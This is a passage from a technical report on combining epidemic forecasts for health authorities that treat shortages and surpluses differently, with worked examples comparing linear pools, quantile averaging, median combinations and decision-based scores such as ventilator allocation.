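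Under linex loss, no team and neither combination beat the benchmark significantly. Coroneo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the forecasts being too low, which linex loss penalizes heavily. But four weeks ahead, the CDC combination's average linex loss was only 5% of the benchmark's in the first half and 41% in the second, a better result against the benchmark than its absolute errors suggest. The difference may instead lack significance because linex loss grows so fast that a few very bad weeks can dominate the benchmark's average, and 20 weeks are too few to rule out chance.

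Their figures also allow a direct check on whether averaging helps more when costs are unequal. The core ensemble is the equally weighted average of eight known teams' forecasts, so its loss can be compared with the teams' average loss, which is what an authority could expect from picking one of them at random. The table shows how much lower the core ensemble's loss was for forecasts four weeks ahead.

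| Loss | June–October | November–March |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 55% | 18% |
| Squared error | 82% | 33% |
| Linex | 82% | 42% |

Averaging reduced linex loss much more than it reduced absolute error. Most of this difference comes from the heavier penalty on large errors rather than the asymmetry, since averaging reduced squared error, which is symmetric, about as much as linex loss. The asymmetry may have contributed in the second half, when averaging reduced linex loss more than squared error.

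The linex loss they used was also only mildly asymmetric for typical errors. They divided each error by that week's deaths before calculating the loss. For the CDC combination four weeks ahead, the average absolute error was about 0.3 of a week's deaths in the first half and 0.6 in the second. For errors of those sizes, the loss from an under-prediction is about 1.2 times the loss from an equal over-prediction in the first half and 1.5 times in the second. The test therefore provides little evidence for an authority that considers a shortage nine times as bad as an equal surplus.

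Coroneo and colleagues also suggest that their linex results may support Elliott and Timmermann's finding that equal weights are less suitable when costs and errors are asymmetric. This support is weak because they tested no other weights. The teams also knew that the hub would judge their point forecasts by absolute error, so they had no reason to forecast high. An authority with linex costs would add a margin to such a forecast before using it.

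They advise health authorities to hold "a large and diverse portfolio of forecasts" and not to rely on one team or a few, and they repeat this advice in a summary for VoxEU, a website on economic policy. The comparison with a random pick supports the advice for all three losses in the table. The case for combining is weaker when the alternative is a team that an authority has good reason to trust, and the same data show a problem that a larger portfolio may not solve.

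### When every model is too low

Over the full 40 weeks, all eight teams and both combinations under-predicted deaths on average at every horizon. Four weeks ahead, the teams' average shortfalls ranged from 2,770 to 8,273 deaths. The CDC combination was too low by 4,641 on average, and the core ensemble by 5,305, which is the mean of the eight teams' shortfalls. Averaging forecasts also averages their biases, so it removes bias only when some models are too high and others too low.

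In the first half, two of the eight teams' four-week-ahead forecasts were too high on average. The core ensemble's average shortfall was 971 deaths, and this bias accounted for about 12% of its mean squared error. In the second half, every team's forecasts were too low on average. The ensemble's average shortfall grew to 9,639 deaths, and the bias accounted for about 60% of its mean squared error. This helps explain why averaging saved much less in the second half.

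The under-prediction probably had several causes. Coroneo and colleagues point to more transmissible variants, which the teams may not have anticipated. They also suggest the teams may have minimized some other loss function, but a team that feared under-prediction would have forecast too high. Reporting the median could explain part of the gap, since the median of a distribution with a long upper tail lies below its mean. But a sound median forecast should be too low only half the time, and half of the CDC combination's four-week forecasts were too low by more than about 2,600 deaths.

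Some of the shortfall may have come from the data rather than the predicted trend. After one week, the CDC combination was already 2,754 deaths too low, more than half of its four-week shortfall. The benchmark, fitted to the same series used to judge the forecasts, was off by only 98 on average at that point. If a team started from a lower count, its forecasts would have been too low from the outset, even if it predicted the number of new deaths correctly.

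A shared bias can make averaging harmful to an authority for which shortages are worse than surpluses. Suppose a missing bed costs 9, an idle bed costs 1, and every model's forecasts are 40 beds too low on average. A single model's error has a standard deviation of 40 beds. Averaging many models with error correlations of 0.6 reduces this to 31, and the combined forecast has the correct spread. If the forecasts centre on 160 beds, the need centres on 200. At these costs the authority would plan for the 0.9 quantile, which is 211 beds under the single model but only 200 under the average.

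| Shared bias (beds too low) | One model: chance of enough beds | One model: expected cost | Average: chance of enough beds | Average: expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70 | 90% | 54 |
| 20 | 78% | 81 | 74% | 69 |
| 40 | 61% | 121 | 50% | 125 |
| 60 | 41% | 198 | 26% | 230 |

With a bias of 40 beds, the average costs slightly more than the single model, even though its errors vary less. Averaging reduces the margin above the central forecast from 51 beds to 40 but does not reduce the bias. The single model's wider margin happened to cover more of that bias, which nobody had allowed for. The bias has to be large, above about 36 beds, before averaging costs more, but the average gives less protection against shortages at every bias in the table except zero.

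The result depends on the combined forecast having a smaller spread, which not every method of combining produces. It also assumes that every model has the same bias. If only some of the models are too low, the average will be less biased than those models.

### Correcting a shared bias

Forecasters can correct the bias by estimating it from past errors and adding it to the forecast. If the bias is constant and the weekly errors around it are independent, 20 past weeks are enough to estimate it well. The remaining uncertainty about the bias raises the standard deviation of the average's error from 31 beds to about 32. In the example, the correction lowers the expected cost from 125 to about 56, compared with 54 if the average had no bias.

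Real biases are less stable. If the CDC had raised its second-half forecasts by 1,309 deaths, the average four-week shortfall in the first half, it would have removed only about a sixth of the second-half shortfall of 7,973. Johns Hopkins University's forecasts were on average 6,590 deaths too high in the first half and 12,129 too low in the second, so correcting for the earlier bias would have increased the second-half shortfall to about 18,700.

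A correction based on the latest error can adapt faster. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add a fraction of the last combined error to the next combined forecast:

corrected forecast = combined forecast + 0.5 × last error

Liu and Vasnev applied a correction for correlated errors to the airline data that Bates and Granger used in 1969. The better of two models had a mean squared error of 188. Averaging the two lowered this to 150, and the correction lowered it to 103, a larger improvement than averaging gave. The correction worked because successive errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54, so a forecast that was too low one month tended to be too low the next. The example covers only 12 months, but Liu and Vasnev also found that a factor of around 0.5 often improved professional forecasts of the US economy, although the benefit had largely disappeared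 for forecasts four quarters ahead.

Epidemic planners face the same problem with old information. When a team makes a four-week forecast, the latest four-week error it can know comes from a forecast made four weeks earlier. Let m be the average error, s the standard deviation of the errors, and r the correlation between errors that far apart. If these stay stable, the correction changes the mean squared error from

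s² + m² to (1.25 − r) × s² + m²/4

The correction halves the bias (the second term) but adds noise unless r is greater than 0.25 (the first term). For the CDC's combined forecast of deaths, r was 0.71 one week ahead and between 0.21 and 0.29 two to four weeks ahead. By this formula, the correction would have cut the mean squared error by about 58% one week ahead and by 22% to 27% at the longer horizons, where almost all the gain comes from halving the bias. These estimates are rough because the errors changed so much between the two halves.

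The correction is likely to fail when an epidemic turns. Just after a peak, the latest known errors may still come from forecasts that were too low, so the correction raises new forecasts that are already becoming too high. For an authority with costs of 9 and 1, this is the less serious mistake. At the start of a new wave, the correction can lower forecasts that need to rise, which is much more serious. The authority could apply only upward corrections, but it would then be adding a safety margin as well as correcting a bias.

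Forecasters can also correct each model before averaging. Liu and Vasnev note that this generally gives a different result from correcting the average, and that it requires estimating more corrections, each with its own uncertainty.

If the authority suspects a bias but cannot estimate it, it can add a safety margin instead. Adding 20 beds to the average's 0.9 quantile raises the expected cost by about 8.5 if there is no bias, and lowers it by about 56 if the models are 40 beds too low. The margin is therefore worth adding if the chance of such a bias is above about 13%. If both errors cost 5, the threshold is 27%. Unequal costs strengthen the case for a margin against shared bias, but not for averaging unbiased models. The authority should first check that the forecasters have not already added a margin.

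The authority could also recalibrate, by checking how often past outcomes exceeded each published quantile and adjusting the quantile it uses. In the example, the average's 0.9 quantile is enough only half the time. To be covered 90% of the time, the authority would have to use the 0.995 quantile. If a hub publishes quantiles only up to 0.99, even the highest would be enough only about 85% of the time.

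Such a check quickly reveals a large bias. Over 20 weeks, a sound 0.9 quantile should fall short about twice, whereas the biased one in the example would fall short about ten times. A smaller bias is harder to detect. A quantile that falls short four times in 20 weeks may really be the 0.8 quantile, but a sound 0.9 quantile would fall short at least that often about 13% of the time. Shortages also tend to come in runs during a wave, so 20 weeks provide less information than 20 independent forecasts would.

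## How the method of combination affects high-end estimates

An authority that fears shortages acts on a high quantile of the combined forecast, which can depend heavily on how the hub combines its models. Suppose three models forecast bed demand as normal distributions, two with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the third with a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 20. An authority that considers a missing bed nine times as bad as an idle one needs the 0.9 quantile. Three common methods give different values for it. Taking the median of the models' 0.9 quantiles gives 113 beds, taking their mean gives 137, and averaging the models' probability distributions gives 170.

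### Three ways to combine distributions

Write Fᵢ(x) for the probability that model i gives to a demand of at most x beds, and Qᵢ(p) for the model's quantile at level p. With n equally weighted models, the methods are:

- **Linear pool:** F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n
- **Quantile averaging:** Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n
- **Median combination:** Q(p) = the middle value of Q₁(p), …, Qₙ(p)

The linear pool takes the mean of the models' probabilities for a given number of beds, while quantile averaging takes the mean of their bed numbers at a given probability. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, note that this distinction hardly matters when the median is used instead of the mean, because the median probability and the median quantile usually produce the same distribution.

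In the example, the models' 0.9 quantiles are 112.8, 112.8 and 185.6 beds, with a median of 113 and an average of 137. The linear pool instead averages the models' probabilities that demand will stay below a given number of beds, and its 0.9 quantile is the number at which that average reaches 0.9. The two low models each give a probability of almost 1 that demand will stay below 150, so together they contribute about 0.667 of the required 0.9. The high model, which also has a one-third weight, contributes the remaining 0.233 at its own 0.7 quantile, or about 170 beds.

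| Quantile level | Median combination | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 120 | 107 |
| 0.6 | 103 | 123 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 113 | 137 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 123 | 151 | 198 |

The linear pool gives a higher number than quantile averaging only above about the 0.68 quantile. An authority would plan for that quantile if it considered a missing bed roughly twice as bad as an idle one. If it considered the two closer to equally bad, the pool would lead it to provide fewer beds than quantile averaging would.

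The linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean, which is the average of the models' means (120 beds here). They differ in how far they spread around it. The variance of the linear pool is

average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

In the example, the pool's variance is 200 + 800 = 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 32 beds. Four-fifths of that variance comes from disagreement between the models, which quantile averaging leaves out. Quantile averaging of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the average of the models' standard deviations, or 13 beds. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) confirms that quantile averaging never gives a larger variance than the pool, whatever the shape of the forecasts.

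Real forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 hospitalizations show the same difference. Kim and colleagues plotted two combinations of these forecasts, and the one that averaged probabilities had noticeably wider intervals than the hub's, which combined quantiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise that averages the distribution curves along a slanted line, between the vertical direction used to average probabilities and the horizontal direction used to average quantiles.

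### What disagreement between models means

The linear pool treats each model as a description of a different possible future, while quantile averaging treats the models as noisy estimates of the same distribution, so high and low estimates should cancel out. Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the two methods based on why the models disagree.

A test with four simulated models of an outbreak in a population of 1,000 compared quantile averaging with the linear pool. When two of the models assumed that immunity wanes and two assumed that it does not, the plausible totals for the year fell into two groups, at 500–1,000 and 1,500–2,000 cases. Quantile averaging put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where none of the models had one. The linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes.

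For the number of cases in the worst week, by contrast, quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes. Waning immunity barely affects the first wave, so the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate of spread was the average of those estimates, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of outcomes.

*Flusion* (2024) describes an influenza model that has used both methods. The model normally averages the quantiles of its three component models. In the first week of one season, the team was unsure whether to trust the latest data point, so it made one set of forecasts with that point and another without it, then combined the two in a linear pool. Averaging the quantiles would have produced a forecast halfway between the two sets, which would have been wrong whether the data point was sound or misleading.

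The choice has large consequences when costs are unequal. The next table shows the expected cost of each provision in the bed example when a missing bed costs 9 and an idle one costs 1.

| Beds provided | If the low models are right | If the high model is right | If each of the three is equally likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (median combination) | 18 | 425 | 153 |
| 137 (quantile averaging) | 37 | 219 | 98 |
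| 170 (linear pool) | 70 | 49 | 63 |

Providing 113 beds is cheaper than providing 170 only if the high model has less than about a 12% chance of being right. An authority with these costs therefore needs a good reason to ignore one of the three models. Sometimes it has one, for instance when the high model is based on misread data.

Disagreement between models can also be a large part of the total uncertainty. In the exercise described in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, differences between models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them. A single model typically covered less than half the range of the combined projection. For a county with 200 hospital beds, the median peak was similar whether restrictions stayed in place or followed a two-week plan, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% if restrictions stayed in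 place and 34% under the two-week plan.

### Whether combined forecasts are wide enough

If the component models are well calibrated but differ from each other, a linear pool of them is too wide. Wang and colleagues give this as part of the reason quantile averaging often performs better. But if the component models are overconfident, the pool's extra width can correct for that. So the better method depends on whether models' intervals are too narrow in practice.

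For influenza, the linear pool has been too wide on average. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary linear pools of 27 models' forecasts with pools narrowed using past results. The models forecast the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness. Over three seasons, the best narrowed pools were slightly more accurate but tended to forecast too low. All the methods under-predicted somewhat in the severe 2017–18 season. The researchers point out that an overly wide pool is more likely to include an extreme season, so it may suit users who particularly want to avoid missing one.

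The hub's intervals for COVID-19 cases were much too narrow when cases were rising. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million forecasts. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, this was true even of the hub's combined forecasts for one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 because of such failures. In the last set it published, most states' case numbers fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

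The upper end of a 95% interval is the 0.975 quantile, which demand should exceed one time in forty. If most of the intervals that missed during growth were too low, as one would expect, an authority that had planned for that quantile would have fallen short in a large share of those weeks. A linear pool gets its extra width from disagreement among the models, so it would have helped only where some of them predicted the growth.

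*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* found that England's combined projections during the Omicron waves fitted the data best while the epidemic was growing or declining and worst around peaks and troughs. A planner deciding on peak capacity would therefore have had the least accurate projections at the critical time.

The strongest evidence for keeping models' disagreement in a combined forecast comes from projections that reach months ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections from four to nine teams in each round and, from the fourth round on, combined them with a trimmed linear pool, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, assessed 14 rounds, using only weeks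 in which the scenarios' assumptions were still plausible. For hospital admissions, the pool's 95% intervals contained 80% of outcomes, compared with 42% for the median single model. The trimmed pool also scored better than an untrimmed pool and a median combination.

Even the trimmed pool was overconfident, since its intervals missed four times as many outcomes as they should have. A planner using it would still have needed to recalibrate or add a margin. Shandross and colleagues conclude that no single method is best everywhere and note that the linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term forecasts.

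### Yes-or-no decisions

The combination method can also reverse a decision about whether to prepare. A linear pool always gives the mean of the models' probabilities of passing a threshold, while a median combination normally gives the median. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50 for a severe season, and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. An authority should then prepare if it uses the mean, 0.20, but not if it uses the median, 0.05.

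The guarantee that averages have under convex losses does not extend to this decision. The cost stays the same until the forecast probability passes 0.1, then jumps because the authority switches from waiting to preparing. The table shows what happens if preparing costs 1 and being unprepared for a severe season costs 10.

| Forecast the authority follows | Cost in a severe season | Cost in a normal season |
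|---|---|---|
| One model picked at random (average cost) | 7 | 0.33 |
| Mean probability, 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Median probability, 0.05 | 10 | 0 |

In a normal season, the authority loses three times as much by following the mean as it would on average by picking a model at random. This could not happen if the loss were convex. Averaging can also do worse than a random pick in a severe season. If the models' probabilities were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, their mean would be 0.083 and the authority would not prepare. It would lose 10, compared with an average of 7 if it picked a model at random.

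In the original example, following the mean has a lower expected cost than following one forecast chosen at random only if the true probability of a severe season is above 10%, the cost-loss ratio. Averaging therefore helps if it puts the forecast on the correct side of the threshold, and no mathematical result guarantees that it will.

A weaker guarantee holds across many users. If authorities' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average cost is a convex function of the probability they all follow. Following the mean probability therefore costs the group no more, on average, than following a forecast picked at random. This is some reassurance for a hub that serves many authorities, but an individual authority with a ratio of 0.1 can still do worse with the mean than with a random pick.

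The same split can arise in capacity decisions. If a hospital in the bed example already has 140 beds, the linear pool gives a 28% chance of needing more. Quantile averaging gives 7% and the median combination almost zero. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, only the linear pool would justify expanding.

### Why the COVID-19 hub chose the median

The US COVID-19 hub at first averaged the models' quantiles. It switched to their median in July 2020 because teams occasionally submitted extreme forecasts, as Evan Ray and colleagues explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. These forecasts resulted from software errors, wrong assumptions or oddities in the data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths at once, which later versions of the data spread over earlier weeks. Teams' forecasts for the state then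 differed by several orders of magnitude.

One such forecast has almost no effect on a median. If the high model in the bed example had a mean of 1,600 beds because of a typing error, the median combination's 0.9 quantile would still be 113 beds. Quantile averaging would give 617 and the linear pool 1,610.

In most weeks, the hub's mean and median combinations scored about the same, but the mean occasionally scored much worse. For deaths in Europe, its average weighted interval score (WIS) was about 666 worse than the median's.

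Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared more methods over a longer period, about 18 months ending in January 2022. They used forecasts from 60 models for the United States, its 50 states and the District of Columbia. One method weighted each model by the inverse of its average past interval score, so a model with half the score of another got twice the weight. Another chose the model with the best past score. The envelope method took the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound from all the models. The table shows how much better each method scored than the mean combination.

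| Method | Weekly deaths, 95% interval | Weekly deaths, WIS | Cumulative deaths, 95% interval | Cumulative deaths, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8% | 7% | 65% | 43% |
| Weights from past scores | 12% | 4% | 32% | 23% |
| Best past model | −20% | −20% | 25% | 18% |
| Envelope | −223% | −252% | −46% | −318% |

The median did much better than the mean for cumulative deaths because extreme forecasts were more common in those data. Its advantage in WIS was 9% in the first half of the test period and 66% in the second. In an earlier study of 40 weeks, Taylor and Taylor found that the mean generally beat the median, so the ranking depends on how many extreme forecasts a hub receives.

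The envelope scored poorly, which suggests that always taking the highest forecast is a poor way for a planner to be safe. With dozens of models, the highest forecast is often a mistake. Choosing the model with the best past performance also did badly for weekly deaths, which is evidence against relying on one model.

Ray and colleagues found that the median's quantiles tended to be lower than the mean's, which is a disadvantage for anyone worried about under-prediction. This made calibration worse for the combined forecasts of cases, which were already too low. Taylor and Taylor also found that the median's quantiles for cumulative deaths were generally a little low. In the national forecasts of weekly deaths, the median's 95% interval scored 4% worse than the mean's.

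The median also uses less of the information in ordinary forecasts. If a hub had many independent models with normal errors, the median's error variance would be about 57% larger than the mean's. Grimbeck (2026), in *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, found that the median was still the better choice in simulated epidemics, because the 15 models' errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median. In Taylor and Taylor's tests, trimming both ends scored nearly as well as the median.

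### Weights from past performance

A hub can also reduce the influence of bad models by training its weights on past forecasts. Ray and colleagues took the ten models with the best recent scores and gave each a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × s)

where s is the model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. If θ is zero, the ten models count equally, and a larger θ favours the models with better scores. The researchers re-estimated θ every week. They fixed their methods in May 2021 and then tested them on new forecasts until March 2022.

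Compared with equal weights, trained weights improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a model can use rising cases to predict rising deaths, and a few models did this consistently well. The hub adopted a trained median for deaths in November 2021. Cases had no similarly useful early signal, and the best model in one month could be among the worst in the next.

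A trained combination can give a model more weight shortly before that model's forecasts fail. In July 2021, during the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth in cases, and it had by far the best score, so the trained combination increased its weight. A few weeks later, the wave began to wane, but Karlen-pypm still predicted growth and had the worst score of all. Something similar happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

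In tests on past data, limiting any one model's weight to 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases, and the hub then adopted a limit of 0.3. In Europe, where many teams forecast only a few countries, trained weights did worse than an equally weighted median for both cases and deaths.

*Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (Bowman, Silk and colleagues, 2020) reports the same delay in Britain. On 1 May 2020, one model became the best at forecasting deaths in South East England, but the trained combinations did not give it a high weight until 11 May. Infections can double several times in the time a hub takes to identify the best model.

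An authority that cares only about the 0.9 quantile might ask the hub to train separate weights for that level. When Ray and colleagues estimated separate weights for each quantile level, overall accuracy fell, and the distributions became narrower and less well calibrated in the tails.

### When one model gives a correct warning

The Delta wave also illustrates the main objection to the median, which is that it discards a single high forecast whether that forecast is a typing error or the only correct warning. This problem recurred in case forecasts. In the states that Ray and colleagues plotted, at most two models accurately predicted the growth at the start of each new wave.

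Ray and colleagues explain why it is difficult to remove the errors before combining forecasts with a method that keeps disagreement. Some models predicted exponential growth that never came, and their forecasts looked much like the few that were right about Omicron. An automatic filter that removed the false alarms would probably have removed the correct warnings too.

Changing the method would also achieve less in a large hub than the three-model example suggests. Suppose 19 models each forecast a mean of 100 beds with a standard deviation of 10, and one model forecasts a mean of either 160 or 1,600 with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the combined quantiles in each case.

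| Method | 0.9 quantile, lone mean 160 | 0.9 quantile, lone mean 1,600 | 0.99 quantile, lone mean 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median combination | 113 | 113 | 123 |
| Quantile averaging | 116 | 188 | 127 |
| Linear pool | 116 | 116 | 177 |

At the 0.9 quantile, a lone warning of 160 beds raises the combined forecast by only about three beds under either method of averaging. The linear pool gives the lone model 5% of the probability, so the warning shows up clearly only in quantiles above 0.95. For the same reason, a wild forecast has little effect on the pool's 0.9 quantile, although it badly distorts quantile averaging. In a hub of this size, the linear pool is therefore a reasonable choice for an authority that plans for very high quantiles, provided the hub first checks for obvious errors.

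Equal weights also imply that the lone model has only a 5% chance of being right. An authority may have reason to think otherwise. At costs of 9 and 1, the best provision is 126 beds if it puts the chance at 10%, and 160 beds if it puts the chance at 20%. The credibility of the warning matters much more here than whether the hub uses a mean or a median.

This is a good reason to publish the component forecasts beside the combined one. A planner who sees that one model's forecast is far above the rest can ask its team why. If the model has treated a reporting backlog as a surge, the planner can ignore the forecast. If the team has included a new variant that the others have left out, the planner should give the forecast more weight than the hub does.

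The display has risks. Most extreme forecasts are wrong, and an official who wants to justify a decision can usually find a model that supports it. A chart of 40 forecasts may also be hard to read. A hub could reduce these problems by keeping the combined forecast as the default, reporting how many forecasts exceed a given capacity, and adding a short explanation from any team whose forecast is far from the others.

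Howerton and colleagues suggest checking whether different methods of combination lead to different decisions. In the original example, all three methods put the 0.9 quantile below 200 beds, so a hospital with that capacity doesn't need to investigate further. For a hospital with 140 beds, the methods lead to different decisions, so it needs to find out why the high model's forecast differs from the others before it decides.

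## Tests of combined forecasts on allocation and preparation decisions

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose a hospital expands only if the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand is above 140 beds. It would expand whether that quantile was 150 or 190, but a change from 135 to 145 would change its decision. Some researchers have therefore scored forecasts by the decisions they would have produced.

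Gerding and colleagues describe a general method for scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to. An analyst specifies the loss for every combination of action and outcome, then finds the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. The forecast's score is the loss from that action under the outcome that occurred. Like the weighted interval score (WIS), such a score gives forecasters no reason to distort their forecasts.

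### Dividing a fixed supply

Gerding and colleagues applied the method to an authority dividing K units of a scarce resource, such as ventilators, among several regions. Let xᵢ be the number of units it sends to region i, and Fᵢ(xᵢ) the forecast probability that the region needs at most xᵢ units. The authority wants to minimize total unmet need, where a region's unmet need is the amount by which its need exceeds its supply.

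An extra unit in region i helps only if the need there exceeds its allocation xᵢ, which has probability 1 − Fᵢ(xᵢ). Suppose this probability is 30% in the north and 10% in the south. Moving one unit north adds about 0.1 to expected unmet need in the south and removes about 0.3 in the north. Further moves keep reducing total expected unmet need until the two probabilities are equal. The best allocation therefore gives every region the same forecast probability of having enough, so each region receives the same quantile of its own forecast, chosen so that the allocations add up to K.

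It makes no difference to this rule whether a shortage costs more than a surplus. Suppose that a missing unit costs u and an idle unit costs o in every region. Because the supply is fixed,

idle units = K − total need + unmet need

and the total cost is

(u + o) × unmet need + o × (K − total need)

The authority cannot change the second term, so it should minimize unmet need whatever u and o are. It should divide its ventilators the same way with costs of 9 and 1 as with costs of 5 and 5, so the first premise of the argument for combining is irrelevant to this decision. The division changes if a shortage costs more in one region than in another. If an unmet need is twice as costly on an island with no neighbouring hospital, the island's chance of a shortage should be half that of the other regions.

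Gerding and colleagues give an example with two regions. Both forecasts are exponential distributions, which are skewed and have every quantile proportional to the mean. The means are 1 and 4, so the best allocation splits any supply in the ratio 1 to 4. The regions turn out to need 1 and 10 units.

| Supply | Allocation | Forecast chance of enough in each region | Unmet need | Unavoidable unmet need | Allocation score |
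|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 63% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 and 8 | 86% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The allocation score is the avoidable part of the unmet need, which is the total unmet need minus the amount that would have remained if the authority had known every region's need in advance. With 5 units, both regions use everything they receive, so no other division could have met more need. With 10 units, the first region has a spare unit that the second could have used. Scores tend to be highest when the supply is close to the total need, because almost any division leaves the same amount unmet when there is far too little, and most divisions cover everyone when there is plenty.

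Unmet need is a convex loss, so the guarantee for averages applies to allocations too. Suppose two regions each need 60 units and the authority has 100. One model's forecasts lead to a division of 80 and 20, which leaves 40 units of need unmet, and another's lead to 30 and 70, which leaves 30 unmet. The average division, 55 and 45, leaves only the unavoidable 20. But the guarantee applies to averaging the divisions themselves. An authority that first combines the forecasts and then finds the best division will usually get a different answer, which could leave more need unmet than the models' divisions do on average.

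### The test on the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tested 14-day-ahead forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., from the winter of 2021–22. They imagined an authority with 15,000 units to divide each week and assumed that every new admission on the target day needed one unit. The 15,000 units were too few at the peak of the Omicron wave and more than enough before and after it. For comparison, they divided the units by population, which requires no forecast.

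The table shows avoidable unmet need for the forecasters who submitted every week for 13 weeks. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Avoidable unmet need, 13-week average | Avoidable unmet need, 3 January | Weighted interval score (WIS), 13-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 389 | 873 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | 865 | – |
| Hub's trained combination | 483 | 1,089 | 87 |
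| CU-select | 502 | 669 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns (another team's combination) | 526 | 1,540 | 67 |
| Hub's baseline | 594 | 1,175 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 1,358 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 1,084 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 1,034 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 995 | 155 |

On average, the hub's combined forecast left 16% less avoidable unmet need than allocating by population, and no individual model beat the population rule. If the authority had picked one of the five individual models at random, excluding the baseline, the avoidable unmet need would have averaged about 851 units, more than twice the combined forecast's 389.

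Two other combinations, the hub's trained one and one that another team built from the hub's models, did worse than the population rule, even though the other team's had the best WIS in the table. A state official who chose by WIS alone would have picked that combination and done worse than one who used only census figures.

The hub's combined forecast also had no advantage when supplies were shortest. On 3 January, around the peak of the wave, it did slightly worse than the population rule and clearly worse than CU-select. Hospitals admitted 19,581 patients that day, so about 4,600 units of need would have gone unmet even with perfect foresight. Using CU-select would have met about 200 more units of need than using the combined forecast. But the authority would have had to know in December to choose CU-select, and over the 13 weeks CU-select left more avoidable unmet need than the combined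 forecast.

The choice of 15,000 units made little difference to the models' ranking on 3 January. When Gerding and colleagues averaged over supplies from 200 to 60,000 units, CU-select and the population rule still ranked above the combined forecast.

Thirteen weeks from one wave are weak evidence for an average advantage of 75 units over the population rule, especially since several of those weeks contributed little. On the first three Mondays in December and the last three in February, supply far exceeded need and the average score was below 100. The comparison also excludes CMU-TimeSeries because it submitted too few forecasts, though it ranked consistently well on allocation in the weeks it did submit.

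The teams did not know their forecasts would be scored on allocation. The teams had also submitted only 23 quantiles for each state, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. They suggest that a hub could avoid both problems by announcing the score in advance and asking teams to submit their proposed allocations.

### Why a cautious total does not help

CU-select's forecasts for 3 January were generally too low, and JHUAPL-Bucky had a better WIS that week (102, compared with 133 for CU-select). But allocating ventilators by JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts would have sent too many to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California, leaving about twice as much avoidable unmet need as using CU-select's. CU-select was the best of the ten models tested that week for dividing the ventilators an authority already had, but an authority that relied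 on it to decide how many to buy could have bought too few.

The allocation score therefore rewards accuracy about the regions' relative needs, and a forecaster cannot improve it by raising every forecast to be safe. In the two-region example, doubling both forecasts gives means of 2 and 8, so the supply is still split 1 to 4. With 10 units, the only change is that each region's forecast chance of having enough falls from 86% to 63%.

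Doubling every forecast can also do harm if some regions' needs are more predictable than others'. Suppose two regions each have a mean need of 100 units, with standard deviations of 10 and 40, and the authority has 250 units. If the forecasts are correct and normal, the best division is 110 units for the more predictable region and 140 for the other, which leaves an expected unmet need of about 4 units. If the forecaster doubles both forecasts out of caution, the supply looks much too small, and a unit sent to the more predictable region seems almost certain to be used. The rule therefore sends 170 units there and only 80 to the other region, and the expected unmet need rises to about 28 units.

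### Preparing for a severe influenza season

The decision whether to prepare depends on costs in a way that dividing a fixed supply does not. Gerlee and colleagues scored influenza forecasts on this decision by using the rule that an authority should prepare when the probability of a severe season exceeds the cost-loss ratio (C/L). Their Value Score is

(E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p)

E_f is the authority's average expense if it follows the forecast, E_b is its average expense if it uses only the historical frequency of severe seasons, and E_p is its average expense with perfect foresight. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than using the historical frequency. The score can fall far below zero.

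The forecasts came from CDC's influenza project. Gerlee and colleagues took each model's forecast from the week when influenza-like illness first rose above its seasonal baseline, usually in autumn. They called a season severe if influenza-like illness peaked at more than 6.6% of outpatient visits. Of the seven seasons they could use, only 2017–18 was severe.

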